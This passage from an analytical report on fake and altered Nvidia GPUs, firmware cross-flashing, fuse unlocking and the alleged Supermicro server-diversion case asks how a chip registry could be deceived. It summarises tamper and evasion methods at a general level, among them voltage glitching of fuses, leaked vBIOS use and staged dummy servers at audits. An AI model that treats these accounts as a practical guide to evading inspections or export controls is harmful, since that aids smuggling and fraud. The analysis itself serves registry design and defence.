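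Forgers can easily get the boards, partly because of US export controls. Workshops in China buy RTX 4090s and move the die and memory to new boards that suit AI servers, which leaves a large supply of original boards and coolers. heise's *Counterfeit GeForce graphics cards* suggests that some of these leftovers end up in the fakes, in which case the forger would not need to fake the stickers and boxes. That is conjecture, but it fits the cases. It would be a problem for a registry that relies on card serial numbers, because after the conversion the chip is in a server in China while the label with its serial number is still on the empty card.

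### The cases from 2024 to 2026

In the January 2024 case, a customer of the American shop NorthWest Repair had bought an Asus RTX 4090 in a pallet of goods returned to Amazon. The shop's technician, who goes by Tony, noticed a fake anti-tamper sticker over one screw and found other screws badly tightened. The RTX 4090 cooler covered the board and burnt-out GPU of an RTX 4080, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon sold a fake RTX 4090 FrankenGPU*. The GPU had not been remarked and still carried its correct code, AD103-300-A1. Tony looked the code up and took the chip for a laptop part, an error that shows why even genuine markings need a reliable list to check them against. Tom's Hardware later corrected the identification.

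Later that year Tony opened an Asus TUF RTX 4090 with the protective film still on it. The die was marked "AD102", but it was a GA102. TweakTown reports that at least one memory chip held 256 megabytes instead of 2 gigabytes, and that the memory was not GDDR6X. The solder also differed from the factory's.

In March 2025 a user of the Chinese video site Bilibili took apart a card sold as a Palit RTX 4090 for 3,800 yuan, about $530. Tom's Hardware's *GPU scam resells RTX 3090 as a 4090* describes a clean exterior and a carefully engraved die, surrounded by capacitors in the pattern of an RTX 3090 chip. The memory chips had no markings. UNIKO's Hardware gives the engraved code as AD102-400-A1, but says that real RTX 4090s carry only 300 or 301 in place of the 400. Unless the site made a mistake, the forger engraved the code of a variant that Nvidia never used in the RTX 4090. The site also describes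 a fake RTX 4080 Super that contained a laptop RTX 3060 chip engraved AD103-400-A1.

Three months later a customer sent a Chinese technician four faulty RTX 4090s, bought from an overseas seller for 10,000 yuan (about $1,394) each. Three were fakes with RTX 30-series dies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Customer sends four RTX 4090s to a repair technician*. Two of the fakes had misplaced QR codes; one of these also had fake memory, and the other had a scarred die. The third had an oddly green substrate, the base on which the die sits, and a thin metal frame that did not sit flat. The technician repaired the genuine card by replacing two memory chips and some capacitors.

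The green fake is the most interesting of the three because somebody may have built a new package to look like an AD102. Thubron's *Repair technician finds three of four RTX 4090s were fakes* reproduces a post by UNIKO's Hardware about a fake with the same flaws, apparently this card, whose capacitors and QR code were both in the right places. Sanding a die does not move the capacitors around it. A new package, however, is hard to reconcile with the reports that all three fakes contained older dies.

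Some sellers ship cards with no GPU at all. In 2025 the repair shop Northridge Fix opened an Asus TUF RTX 4090 from eBay and found that the GPU and memory were missing. Tom's Hardware's *Used RTX 4090 from eBay shows up with no GPU chip* also describes a buyer who removed the GPU and memory from a working RTX 4090 and returned the rest to the seller with the same serial number.

When a memory chip shortage pushed up graphics card prices, a Gigabyte RTX 4080 appeared on the Chinese second-hand site Xianyu for $143.50, about 12 percent of its launch price. The seller said it was broken. According to Tom's Hardware's *DRAM shortage fuels fake GPU scams*, a technician known as Brother Zhang found loose screws, a partly cracked board and suspect memory. The die was marked as an AD103, the chip used in the RTX 4080, but it was a laptop RTX 3060 chip.

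The most convincing fake surfaced in April 2026, when NorthWest Repair received an Asus ROG Strix RTX 4090 that a customer had bought on eBay and that no computer would detect. Thubron's *Repair shop discovers near-perfect fake RTX 4090* describes how Tony, at the shop, found a short circuit in the memory's power supply and ran up to 10 amps through it. This normally heats the faulty part, but nothing heated up. Under a microscope, he saw that someone had removed solder from one small pad. He then noticed that the forger had shaved the memory chips and engraved them with GDDR6X markings, and had also shaved and engraved the GPU.

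Club386's *This fake Nvidia GeForce RTX 4090 looks scarily convincing* reports that Tony compared the GPU with a GA102 from an RTX 3090, and that the two looked the same apart from the engraving. He never established what the memory chips really were. "To a trained eye such as myself, I missed it," he said.

Tony believes that only a factory could have done work this good. A reader commenting on Tom's Hardware's *RTX 4090 sent for repair is a sophisticated fake* disagreed, arguing that swapping chips takes little skill if the card never has to work, and that the disturbed pad was a sign of poor workmanship. The reader is more convincing about the soldering. The engraving is better evidence for Tony's view, since it fooled a technician who transplants GPUs himself, and heise presumes that the forger had a laser marker.

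Later fakes were cruder in some ways. In June 2026 Brother Zhang examined an RTX 4090 that had cost 1,500 yuan, about $222. Its die was plastic. *Scammers in China sell $222 RTX 4090 with fake GPU die*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that the date code engraved on the die gave a manufacturing date in 2030. The parts that GAO's fictitious company bought had similarly impossible dates. There was no QR code, and scrap chips filled the memory positions. TechSpot adds that the lettering was in the wrong font and the forger had glued parts to the board to fill the gaps.

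In the most recent case, from October 2026, a Russian buyer paid 30,000 rubles (about $350) for a bare RTX 4090 board as a repair project. The board had no cooler, which made it hard to test before paying. Tom's Hardware's *Buyer pays $350 for broken RTX 4090 project* reports that the repair specialist who examined it found dummy components. According to HardverFokusz.hu's *Hamis GeForce RTX 4090 kártyát lepleztek le* (2026), the colour and surface of the GPU's substrate were wrong, the memory was ordinary GDDR6, and the die design probably came from an RTX 3090 Ti. The accounts differ on whether there was an old GPU under the engraving or none at all. The soldering looked professional.

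### What gave the cards away

| Where to look | Genuine RTX 4090 | What the fakes showed | Cooler off? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Screws and seals | Intact and evenly tightened | Loose screws, a fake anti-tamper sticker | No |
| Start-up | The computer detects the card and the driver names it | No picture, or no detection at all | No |
| Capacitors around the die | AD102 layout | GA102 layout, sometimes with one standing proud at the top right | Yes |
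| QR code | In the very corner at the bottom left, below a small dot | Above the dot, or missing | Yes |
| Substrate and frame | Normal colour, frame fully seated | Green or otherwise odd colour, thin or loose frame | Yes |
| Die engraving | AD102-300 or AD102-301, with a possible date | Impossible date, wrong font, scarred surface | Yes |
| Memory chips | GDDR6X markings | Blank, wrong type, or shaved and re-engraved | Yes, and sometimes a microscope |
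| Board and solder | Factory finish | Disturbed pads, faint streaks from washing, darkened glue | Yes, and usually a microscope |

Nearly all the physical signs are under the cooler, and some are visible only after the technician cleans the thermal paste off the chip. Of the two signs that are not under the cooler, loose screws show only that somebody has opened the card. Starting the card is a much better test, because even someone who knows nothing about capacitors can see that the computer doesn't detect a GPU.

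The capacitor layout is the best of the other signs, because re-engraving the die does not change it. An inspector needs a photograph of the genuine chip for comparison, and the layouts in the table would not help with an H100. The green fake of June 2025 suggests that forgers can get the layout right, although the otherwise excellent card of April 2026 still had the old one. The fakes have not improved steadily, and they probably come from several workshops.

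### Cards that do not work

None of the documented RTX 4090 fakes worked, partly because they came to light when people sent broken cards to repair shops. A fake with a lesser GPU that ran well enough might never reach a technician. In March 2025, heise said it was not known whether working fakes were in circulation, or whether they could fool the programs that identify a card's model.

There is some evidence of working cards sold in the wrong box. Thubron mentions an Amazon customer who opened an RTX 5080 box and found an RTX 5060 Ti. A reader commenting on one of the 2024 articles said that his RTX 4080 Super, also from Amazon, was really an RTX 4070 Ti, and that the serial number on the card matched the box. The comment is unverified, but if it is accurate, a label check would have passed that card. The next section covers cards that work but report a false model because of their firmware.

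No source shows how common the fakes are. Northridge Fix says it gets stripped RTX 4090s all the time, but that is one repair shop's impression, based only on the cards people send in. Several of the cases reached the press through the same two technicians, Tony and Brother Zhang, so the list partly reflects where those two work.

A fake card that does not work can still fool a buyer who does not test it. Sellers often prepare the buyer for a dead card by calling it broken or damaged in shipping, or by selling it without a cooler, so the buyer expects to repair it. A dead fake can also fool an inspector who only counts cards or reads labels. If asked, the holder could say that the registered accelerator has failed and is waiting for repair, which is believable because accelerators that run at full load for years do fail.

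### Fake data-centre accelerators

No confirmed case of a fake A100, H100 or H200 appears to have reached the press. Chinese police and court files may contain some.

The closest thing to a suspected fake is in *GPU authenticity*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum. The H100 comes as a PCIe card, which fits an ordinary server slot, and as an SXM5 module, which needs a special board. The original poster had bought a couple of second-hand PCIe cards and found that they reported device ID 0x2330, which belongs to the SXM5 version, instead of 0x2331. The cards also had warranty stickers that he did not expect on factory-sealed cards. Otherwise they looked fine.

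One respondent suggested running Nvidia's attestation software, which would establish "to a degree of certainty" that the chip was a real H100. He added that the check would still succeed if someone had moved an SXM5 chip onto a PCIe card and got it to work. Attestation identifies the chip, so a registry that also records the product's form factor would have to check that separately.

The thread does not establish what the cards were. Some unusual data-centre cards in circulation are not fakes. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Hopper H100 Data Center GPU With Monstrous 120GB HBM3* covered an H100 PCIe card with 120 gigabytes of memory, which Nvidia had not announced. Tom's Hardware reported second-hand A100s in China with more processing units enabled than the official model, which may have been prototypes or modified cards. On the TechPowerUp forum, trashbag123 (2024) described an older V100 from eBay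 that worked but showed up as a different V100 variant. These cases show that an accelerator's reported identity can be wrong or unfamiliar, but none involves a cheap chip under a false engraving.

Buyers in this market also seem to test what they buy, and someone who pays for an H100 to train models will quickly find out if it does not run. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) describes a smuggler who drove around the western United States with a GPU testing rig in his Prius. Notebookcheck's *Gray-market repairs for banned Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs surge in China*, which draws on Reuters, says that about a dozen workshops in Shenzhen repair these accelerators. One refurbishes up to 500 AI GPUs a month and checks them in a room of 256 servers.

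That probably explains much of the lack of cases, but it gives a registry little reassurance, because nobody expects to use a dummy in a holder's own rack. The repair trade must also produce dead boards and failed chips, which would look more convincing in a rack than a piece of plastic.

### What each side stands to gain

Sellers in the documented cases got between $143.50 and $1,394 for each fake card. They had to find a new victim for each sale, and each victim had a reason to complain. The buyer of the three fakes in June 2025 planned to return them for a refund.

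A diverter earns more than someone who sells cards with the wrong chip inside, and his buyer has no reason to complain because the accelerator is real. The registry still lists it as being where it should be. Notebookcheck reports that repairs cost 10,000 to 20,000 yuan per card, roughly a tenth of the original price, which implies an original price of about $14,000 to $28,000 per accelerator. Traders said a server with Nvidia's newer B200 chips could sell for more than 3 million yuan, about $418,000.

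The alleged Supermicro scheme involved $2.5 billion in sales, and the defendants allegedly diverted more than $510 million worth of servers to China, according to TechRadar's *The biggest heist of the US-China Chip War*. Dummy servers helped protect the whole scheme from inspectors.

A dummy costs little by comparison. The card with the plastic die sold for $222, including the seller's profit. Even if a passable imitation of an H100 cost ten times as much, that would be 8 to 16 percent of the price of a real one.

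## Firmware cross-flashing and the model a GPU reports

Plugging in one of the fake RTX 4090s described above usually exposes it, because the computer finds no working GPU. Other cards start normally but report the wrong model. Changing the reported model requires no soldering or engraving, so the screws, seals and die markings may all be genuine. How much a registry can rely on the reported model depends on where the computer gets that information.

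### Where the reported model comes from

A graphics card gives the computer a device ID, a vendor ID for the company that designed the GPU, and subsystem numbers for the company that built the card. The operating system uses these numbers to choose a driver, the software through which other programs use the GPU. The driver then looks up the device ID in its list of models.

On recent cards, fuses in the die fix the device ID, but on older ones, resistors on the board set part of it, and the vBIOS could override them. The vBIOS sets the name, clocks and power limits, but it can't add a processing block that the die doesn't have.

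Flashing one card "into" another can mean three different things. Changing the reported name makes the computer display another model without making the card faster. Changing the clocks and power limits makes the card somewhat faster or slower but doesn't change the model. Enabling disabled units or memory can make a card much more capable, and it may still report its old name. In a registry, a false name would put the wrong model in an entry, while enabled units would leave the model correct but make its listed specification wrong.

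### Old chips under new names

Around 2010, sellers defrauded gamers by flashing old, cheap cards with a vBIOS that reported the name of a newer model. HotHardware's *NVIDIA's GeForce GPU BIOS Signature Lock Finally Defeated By New Modding Tools* describes the practice as close to an epidemic. Several YouTube reviewers later bought suspect cards, and most contained much older GPUs, often with far less memory than the computer displayed, according to Wccftech's *Updated GPU-Z Alerts Users About Graphics Cards With Fake GPUs*.

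GPU-Z, a free program that displays a graphics card's specifications, had been showing some of these false values. Its publisher, TechPowerUp (2018), added a warning that October. The program now puts "[FAKE]" in front of the card's name when it finds any of 14 old die designs under a newer name. This check does not require a list of the models forgers might imitate. TechPowerUp's example was a fake RTX 2060, a card that Nvidia had not yet released. According to TechPowerUp in Tom's Hardware's *GPU-Z Can Now Sniff Out Fake Nvidia Graphics Cards*, most of the fakes were sold in China, though some reached Western buyers through eBay.

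The forum thread *I flashed a GTS 450 sold as a fake 1050TI* describes how the owner of one such card replaced its false firmware with firmware for a GTS 450, the model it really was. Windows then recognised a GTS 450 and installed the right driver, and games ran, but GPU-Z still flagged the card as fake. This was probably because Nvidia made the GTS 450 with two die designs, and the replacement firmware gave the card the device ID of the other design. On this old card, the device ID changed with the firmware but the die's own identity did not. GPU-Z detected the mismatch by comparing the two, a check that has also flagged some apparently genuine workstation cards.

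### Signed firmware

Nvidia began to close this route in 2014 with its Maxwell GPUs. In *NVIDIA Falcon Microprocessor Security*, Ritger (2014), writing on Nvidia's behalf, told the volunteers who write Nouveau, an open-source driver for Nvidia cards, that some functions of the chip would work only with firmware Nvidia had signed. The list of restricted functions was short, but he expected it to grow with each generation.

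A signature is a number that Nvidia computes from the firmware with a secret key. Anyone can check it, but only the key holder can produce a valid one, and changing the firmware invalidates the signature. According to the Linux kernel documentation's *Falcon (FAst Logic Controller)*, the GPU contains several small control processors called Falcons, and some of their code sits in read-only memory. When the GPU starts, this code checks the signature on the most trusted firmware, which then checks the signatures on the rest. Some of the trusted firmware is stored in the vBIOS, according to the same documentation's *FWSEC (Firmware Security)*, and it finishes checking the other control processors' firmware before the driver loads. Both documents describe designs up to Ampere, the generation that includes the RTX 30 series and the A100.

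The change also affected people who were not trying to deceive anyone. Overclockers could no longer edit their own cards' firmware, and Phoronix's *NVIDIA Provides A Surprise For Pascal GPU Owners Wanting Open-Source* reported that Nouveau could not raise the clocks on GeForce 900 cards.

HotHardware credits signing with eliminating the overwhelming majority of fake GPUs. That is probably right about newer chips, but the fraud continued with older ones. In October 2019, TechPowerUp (2019) extended GPU-Z's warning to cards sold as GTX 10-series models that contained Kepler dies, from the generation before Maxwell. A Kepler GPU doesn't enforce the newer signing rules, so it can still run a false vBIOS that reports a newer chip's name. Accelerators of Kepler's age are now too slow to matter to a registry, but the same problem will recur whenever a registry starts to depend on a security feature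 that older accelerators lack.

### What the 2023 tools did

*NVIDIA BIOS Signature Lock Broken, vBIOS Modding and Crossflash Enabled* (TechPowerUp, 21 August 2023) reported that two new programs by separate developers, OMGVflash and NVflashk, bypassed the signature check on cards up to the RTX 20 series. According to the article, they also bypassed the vendor check, which stops owners from installing another card maker's vBIOS, on cards up to the RTX 4090.

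The second claim is better supported. Cross-flashing uses genuine Nvidia-signed firmware, so it passes the chip's signature check. The owner of a later RTX 4090 limited to 1.07 volts could restore the 1.1-volt maximum of earlier cards, and the owner of Nvidia's own version could install firmware from another maker's card with a higher power limit. In both examples the card remained an RTX 4090. Its apparent maker may change, which matters to a registry that records who assembled each card.

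The claim about signatures is weaker. Both tools were lightly altered copies of NVFlash, Nvidia's program for writing firmware to a card, and TechPowerUp found only a few changes in the code. Those changes are enough to make the program write a file it would otherwise reject, but they do not affect the chip's own check at start-up. Some of TechPowerUp's readers doubted the headline for similar reasons. One concluded from the developer's comments that the tool would accept only official firmware. Another wrote that counterfeiters used to edit the vBIOS to change the reported model, and that signing had made this essentially impossible.

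The article's examples are all about clocks, voltage, power and noise, and it gives none of a signed card that started under another model's name after its owner used these tools. The 2023 release is therefore good evidence that a recent card may not be running its factory firmware, but poor evidence that its owner can change the model name it reports.

### Limits in drivers, firmware and fuses

Most news since 2023 has been about lifting the limits that manufacturers put on cheaper models. How well a limit resists removal depends on whether it is in the driver, the firmware, the board or the fuses, and manufacturers don't always say which.

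| Card | What was limited | Where the limit sat | What lifted it | Reported model afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RTX 3060 | Speed of mining Ethereum | The driver, at least in part | One of Nvidia's own beta drivers | No sign of a change |
| RTX 4090 | 24 GB of memory | Board and firmware | A new board, more memory chips and leaked firmware | Still RTX 4090 |
| RTX 20, 30 and 40 series | Speed of some AI arithmetic | Firmware | A firmware exploit | No change reported |
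| CMP 170HX | Memory and arithmetic | Firmware in part, fuses in part | Software, then an electrical attack on the fuses | No change reported |

#### The mining limiter on the RTX 3060

In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up gaming cards, and Nvidia gave the RTX 3060 a limiter that slowed mining. Nvidia spokesman Brian Del Rizzo said the limiter was more than a driver feature. It depended on a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the vBIOS, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated*. A month later, Nvidia accidentally removed the limit in a beta driver.

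Two German test sites, HardwareLuxx and ComputerBase, confirmed that the driver was enough to lift the limit. Mui's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 3060 Cryptomining Limiter Can Be Bypassed* reports that HardwareLuxx put the original vBIOS back on its card and still got more than 41 million hashes, or mining attempts, a second. TechPowerUp (2021) went a little too far in concluding that the limiter had been purely a matter of the driver. Nvidia's own driver lifted the limit, and a handshake between three parts would also fail if that driver left it out. The episode does show that a driver can be enough to remove a limit that has support in the silicon.

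TechPowerUp reported that Nvidia was assigning new device IDs to later cards so that drivers could recognise them and apply the limit. Software can therefore use a device ID to decide how fast a card may run.

#### RTX 4090s with twice the memory

The Chinese trade in moving RTX 4090 chips to new boards can also double the card's memory from 24 to 48 GB, and factories sell kits for the job. Tom's Hardware's *$142 upgrade kit and spare modules* describes how a technician known as VIK-on moved the GPU and its memory to one of these boards, added memory chips salvaged from defective cards, and installed leaked, modified firmware (vBIOS). PC Gamer's *Upgrading an RTX 4090 to 48 GB of VRAM is slightly easier* reports that the leaked vBIOS makes the GPU accept other amounts of memory, so the extra chips would have been of little use without it.

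TweakTown's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 4090 modded with 48GB VRAM sells for $3400* describes a 48 GB card on sale in China that GPU-Z still identified as an RTX 4090, with the usual AD102 die and 16,384 processing cores. Only the memory had changed. A registry would accept this card if it compared only names, but not if it also compared memory size.

It is unclear how the firmware gets past the signature check. PC Gamer calls it a leaked Nvidia vBIOS, which could carry a valid signature if Nvidia built it for some internal purpose. Tom's Hardware calls it modified, which would normally break the signature. If it is a genuine leak, nobody defeated the check, because a signature shows that Nvidia approved the firmware but not that Nvidia meant it for this card.

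#### Half-speed AI arithmetic

By 2026 owners could remove a different limit from RTX 20, 30 and 40 cards. Nvidia had made these gaming cards run matrix arithmetic at half speed when it kept a more precise running total. Its professional cards from the RTX 20 and 30 generations do not have the limit. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 20, 30, and 40-series GPUs hacked* reports that a firmware exploit doubled an RTX 4090's peak rate, from about 166 to 332 trillion operations a second. The gains in practice were smaller. One RTX 4090 owner measured a gain of 12 to 34 percent on matrix multiplication in a common 16-bit format, and chatbots produced text at about the same speed, since that depends mainly on memory.

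The developer of the original project considers the RTX 50 series out of scope, so the lack of a version for those cards is weak evidence about their security. The projects change how fast a card calculates, and the report does not mention a new name or device ID.

#### The CMP 170HX

The best evidence on fuses comes from the CMP 170HX, which Nvidia launched in 2021 for Ethereum miners at $4,300. It has the same GA100 die as the A100, a controlled data-centre accelerator. Nvidia sold the card with 8 or 10 gigabytes of usable memory, 70 working processing units compared with the A100's 108, and a slow connection to the computer.

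For several years most people thought the CMP 170HX was useless for AI. Hackaday's *Hacking an Nvidia CMP 170HX Crypto GPU for EM Sim Work* (2024) attributed the limit on its arithmetic to fuses said to slow the instruction that multiplies two numbers and adds a third, which AI software uses constantly. Programmers first got around the limit by avoiding that instruction, without modifying the card. Niconiconi's review *All GB/s without FLOPS* measured 6.25 trillion operations a second at 32-bit precision this way. Xing's *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) used the same idea and reported more than 15 times the original speed.

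In 2026 a program called CMP Unlocker restored the instruction itself. A user who rented eight unlocked cards that July published benchmarks in *Cheaper way to go 1T vram(170hx + 4 sparks)*, on Nvidia's developer forum. Each card reached 12.6 trillion operations a second with the restored instruction, compared with 0.39 trillion when locked. Software had therefore removed much of what had seemed to be a permanent hardware limit. Arithmetic on 8-bit integers was still slow, at about a quarter of the speed of 16-bit arithmetic, whereas on an A100 it is about twice as fast as 16-bit.

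CMP Unlocker also made more memory available, up to 64 GB on the 8 GB card. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM*, this memory was already on the package. Nvidia may have disabled some of it because it was faulty and the rest only to distinguish the models, so the usable amount varies from card to card. The program builds on a paper by Jon Pry about defeating the chip's Falcon security processor. It did not restore the data lanes lost because Nvidia left 12 capacitors off the board.

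A few months later, in November 2026, a researcher who goes by Kate reported that briefly disturbing the power supply as the chip started let her write to fuses that Nvidia had locked. Tom's Hardware's *Techie uses voltage glitching hack to turn $2,500 Nvidia 8GB cryptomining GPU* reports that after she did this to ten cards, nine had 80 gigabytes of working memory and the tenth had 64. The cards had between 120 and 126 working processing units, more than an A100 has.

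A fuse can be burned only once, but this does not reliably limit a chip if burning the fuse adds a feature. Kate objected to Nvidia's design because some of its fuses work this way. In the GA100, some limits were fuses that Nvidia had not burned. If burning could only remove features, an attacker who gained control of the fuses could not use them to improve a chip.

Kate's claim that the modified card beat the A100 is less solid. It rests on one benchmark of 16-bit arithmetic, in which the modified card reached 85.9 trillion operations a second and the A100 72.5 trillion. TechRadar's *Voltage glitch unlocks 80GB on Nvidia's CMP 170HX* points out that she had not tested tensor performance, which matters more for AI. Sources disagree about whether the modification restores NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs that large training runs need. The Russian article *Плата за $8 позволила превратить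 видеокарту Nvidia с 8 ГБ доступной памяти* (2026) says that one card regained it. IlSoftware.it's *NVIDIA CMP 170HX, una modifica sblocca 80 GB di memoria HBM* says that it needs further hardware work. IlSoftware.it also reports that the job can take up to 48 hours per card and that a mistake can ruin the card. Kate says she told Nvidia before publishing, and Nvidia had made no public comment.

People have a good financial reason to unlock these cards. They sold for around $250 before CMP Unlocker and between $2,500 and $3,000 by November, while an 80 GB A100 can cost $20,000 or more.

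None of these accounts includes the model name that an unlocked card reports. The owner unlocks the card to use it, so a new name would bring no benefit. Even if the name stayed the same, a registry would have a problem, because its entry for a "CMP 170HX" would describe a weak mining card, while the card itself might be able to do much of the work an A100 can.

### What carries over to data-centre accelerators

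The CMP 170HX is close to direct evidence for the A100 generation because it uses the same die. People with physical possession of the card have defeated both its signed firmware and its locked fuses. However, neither attack was on an actual A100, and public accounts don't mention anyone changing a chip's unique number or giving it another chip's number. An attack on a chip's features doesn't establish that its identity can be changed, even when fuses hold both.

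Two A100s with the same model name may also differ in their protection. During a parts shortage, Nvidia began to sell versions of the 80 GB A100 card and five other Ampere models without an external security chip, according to NVIDIA's *Introduction of Alternate Ampere PCIe Products Without CEC*. These versions kept the GPU's built-in root of trust, the fixed code that begins the chain of signature checks. Only the part number distinguishes the two versions, so a registry has to record it as well to track how well a card resists tampering.

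The unexplained second-hand A100s on sale in China have 7,936 cores, or 124 processing units, according to Tom's Hardware's *Enhanced Nvidia A100 GPUs appear in China's second-hand market*. Before Kate's work, extra units on a GA100 pointed to an unusual origin inside Nvidia, such as an engineering sample or a special order. They could now also result from tampering.

There is much less evidence for the H100 and its successors. No public case shows anyone running altered firmware on these chips, rewriting their fuses or making them report another model. The closest case is in *GPU authenticity*, which describes second-hand H100s that reported the wrong device ID, but altered firmware is only one possible cause.

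This lack of public reports could mean that the newer chips are more secure. Nvidia has had years to improve them, and they carry the hardware keys that attestation uses. It could equally mean that the people who would publish have had little reason to try. A CMP 170HX was cheap and had most of its memory switched off, so hobbyists could afford to break a few and stood to gain a lot. An H100 costs far more and already has most of its blocks enabled, so there is little to unlock. The people with most to gain from a false H100 would be diverters, and they would not publish.

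*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, an independent security analysis of the feature that protects data on recent Nvidia GPUs from the owner of the machine, describes the system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Its experiments tested whether data stayed protected as it moved between the processor and the GPU, not whether an owner could misstate the GPU's model.

The CMP 170HX had been on sale for about five years before anyone publicly bypassed its main limits. A registry would have to trust the accelerators it records today for at least that long, and it would need a way to lower its confidence in a whole generation when someone publishes an attack.

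### False reports from the host's software

It is easier to make a computer report a false model by changing the computer's software than by altering the card. The GPU passes its details to the driver, which passes them to a management program, which displays them or sends them over a network. Whoever administers the machine controls every step after the first, and can falsify the report there without defeating a signature or a fuse, whatever the card's generation. The report can also describe a card that isn't there, which is how people have faked GPUs on computing rental networks.

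Buyers and journalists routinely accept screenshots of what a GPU reports as evidence of its hardware. Tom's Hardware's *Upgraded Nvidia RTX 5090 gets 128GB VRAM and $13,000 price tag* covered a card with four times the normal memory. The memory chips that would make this simple were not yet on the market, so the factory would have needed either unreleased parts or a board with unusually many chips. The article nevertheless took a screenshot from nvidia-smi, Nvidia's standard management tool, as proof that the modification worked. The card may well be real, but someone could have produced the same screenshot by editing an image or altering a copy of the tool.

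If an inspector moves a card to a computer that its holder doesn't control, any false report from the original host's software disappears, but a rewritten vBIOS stays on the card and gives the same wrong model name in the new machine.

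## Filling registry entries with chips that are not there

An inspector cannot check a card by moving it to a neutral computer if the card is not there. In the best-documented attempt to fool an inspection of AI hardware, prosecutors say the servers in the warehouse were replicas that did not work. The scheme they describe used cardboard boxes, stickers and a hair dryer, and did not require altering any firmware.

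### The Supermicro-linked case

Federal prosecutors in Manhattan unsealed the indictment on 19 March 2026. It charges three men connected with the server maker Supermicro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder, board member and senior vice president, and Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in the Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside broker whom prosecutors call a "fixer". The indictment refers to the company only as a "U.S. Manufacturer", but Supermicro, which is not a defendant, has acknowledged that the case concerns its people.

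The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes an alleged scheme in which Liaw and Chang had executives of a Southeast Asian firm, "Company-1", order servers as if for the firm's own use. The servers, many of them assembled in the United States, went to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1. A logistics firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes before they went on to China. The servers contained Nvidia B200, H100 and H200 chips, which need a licence for export to China, and neither the defendants nor the manufacturer had one.

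Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The $510 million covers only the US-assembled servers that prosecutors say went to China from late April to mid-May 2025. New export rules were due to start on 13 May, and *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Liaw had texted an executive at Company-1: "We need to speed these up before May 13!"

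Prosecutors have not published a total for the diverted servers. An FBI official quoted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* says "hundreds", but the same official's statement in a near-identical release says "significant quantities". "Hundreds" looks too low. At the Chinese street price of about $418,000 for a server with B200 chips, $510 million would buy about 1,200 servers, and Supermicro presumably charged less.

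CRN's *Supermicro Co-Founder, Two Others Charged In Alleged Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Operation* puts Company-1's purchases from Supermicro at about $99.7 million in the last quarter of fiscal 2024, making it the manufacturer's eleventh-largest customer. As its orders grew quickly, Supermicro's compliance team put holds on shipments and began audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds lifted. According to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), Chang also helped to produce false leases suggesting that Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. A registry that relies on a manufacturer's own certifications would have the same weakness, since a senior salesman can pressure the people who certify.

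The checks themselves came in three rounds.

| When | Who checked | What allegedly happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late 2024 | Supermicro's compliance staff | Chang arranged for a "friendly" auditor, also a Supermicro employee |
| August 2025 | Supermicro's compliance staff, in a stricter audit | Sun and Chang staged dummy servers in Company-1's warehouses, and Sun reported a count of 2,107 units in three of them |
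| December 2025 | An officer of the US Commerce Department | Sun and another broker relabelled dummies beforehand, and Sun met the officer under the name "Michael" |

Sun expected the August operation to need about 100 people, forklift operators, meals and a shuttle bus between the hotel and the warehouse. The Justice Department says the defendants staged thousands of dummies, while Gerut says hundreds. The count of 2,107 fits the department's figure better, if most of those units were dummies.

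During the August audit, the auditor was allegedly off site, enjoying entertainment that Company-1 had paid for, and the broadcaster KEYT reports that Sun sent him photos and videos of the staged servers. The audit is therefore poor evidence of how convincing the dummies were, but better evidence that inspection by photograph is unreliable. When Sun reported that the audit had gone well, Liaw replied "That's spectacular!" New orders followed within days, so passing the audit brought in more servers to divert.

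The December inspection was a better test because a federal officer came in person. Sun allegedly claimed to work for Company-1's law firm and made false statements about servers that were already in China. The Justice Department calls the staging an "attempt to pass" the inspection but does not say what the officer concluded. It published surveillance footage of Sun and the broker preparing the dummies.

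The origin of the stickers matters for a registry. Singh, Freifeld and Nellis, reporting on the indictment, write that labels were moved from the real machines to the dummies left behind. The Justice Department says only that the two men used the hair dryer to remove and affix labels and serial number stickers on the boxes and the dummies. By December the real servers were presumably long gone, and some of the dummies had already been used in the August audit. The men may have been peeling off old numbers so that the same replicas could stand for whichever servers the officer had come to see. This is a guess, but if it is right, a single dummy could cover several missing servers over successive inspections.

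The stickers also identified servers, whereas a chip registry lists chips. A server of this class usually holds eight accelerators, so 2,107 servers would account for nearly 17,000 registry entries. An inspector who accepts the number on the outside of a server accepts eight entries without seeing any of the chips. In December an inspector would have seen even less, because the men had put the dummies back in the manufacturer's boxes. The boxes should have been a warning, since few genuine customers spend hundreds of millions of dollars on AI servers and leave them in a warehouse for months.

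Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, which The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* lists as conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The March indictment had charged him with the first three. His sentencing is set for 8 September 2027, according to UA.News' *In the US, Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in China technology case*, which relays a Taipei Times report.

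Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court by the time of Sun's plea (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). Liaw's trial was set for 2 November, according to a July report in Börse Express (*Super Micro Computer Aktie*, 2026). Supermicro said in August, after an independent review, that its current senior managers had not known of the scheme. Sun's plea to four counts leaves little doubt that servers went to China, but it does not confirm every detail in the indictment, and the claims about Liaw and Chang remain allegations.

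### Four things behind a false entry

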